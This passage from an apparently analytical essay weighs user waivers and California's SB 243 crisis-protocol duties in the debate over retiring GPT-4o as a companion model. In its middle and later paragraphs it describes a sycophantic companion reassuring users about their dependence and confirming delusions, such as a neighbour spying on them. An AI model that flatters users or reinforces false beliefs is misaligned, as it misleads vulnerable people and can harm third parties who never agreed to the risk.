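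A website that resells an old model to Californians is also an operator under SB 243. Listing psychological risks in its terms, as just4o.chat does, doesn't replace a crisis protocol. Someone who runs a model at home for their own use doesn't make it available to anyone else, so the law probably imposes no duties on them.

### Waivers and the right to choose a risk

Some users offer to accept the risks. The petition *Don't Retire GPT-4o* asks OpenAI to keep the model for verified adults who pay, and to give everyone else safer models. It quotes a user with ADHD who credits GPT-4o with "the first normal year of my entire life". The #keep4o movement wants a formal "Safety Waiver". In its survey, 47% of accessibility users said that their therapists viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none reported a negative view. This evidence is second-hand and comes from supporters, but a company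 can't simply assume that such people are mistaken about their own lives.

Users have a strong claim to keep a model when the risk falls mainly on those who accept it. Adults can make worse decisions than keeping a flattering chatbot without having to justify each one. Withdrawing a companion to prevent serious harm to some users is also certain to harm a larger number.

A waiver works badly in a crisis, because someone who signs it on an ordinary day may later become delusional or suicidal and be in no condition to reconsider. A sycophantic companion can also distort the user's judgement of the companion, since a user who asks it whether they have become too dependent may well get a reassuring answer. This second argument has limits, because a company could use it to dismiss every satisfied customer, and most people who like a warm chatbot aren't deluded about it.

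A waiver also cannot cover anyone except the user who signs it. If a companion confirms a user's false belief that a neighbour is spying on them, the neighbour has not agreed to the risk. Bereaved families have brought some of the suits against OpenAI, and state attorneys general have brought others. A user's waiver might not stop either kind of suit, so waivers would give the company less legal protection than campaigners seem to expect. SB 243 has no provision that lets users waive its crisis protocol.

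An adult's consent is therefore a good reason to allow romance, endearments and even extravagant praise, but not to switch off the response to a suicidal message. A company could still let users decide in advance whether the companion keeps its name and voice in an emergency, and which friend it suggests they call. That would address one of their most reasonable complaints, that the character disappears when they need it most.
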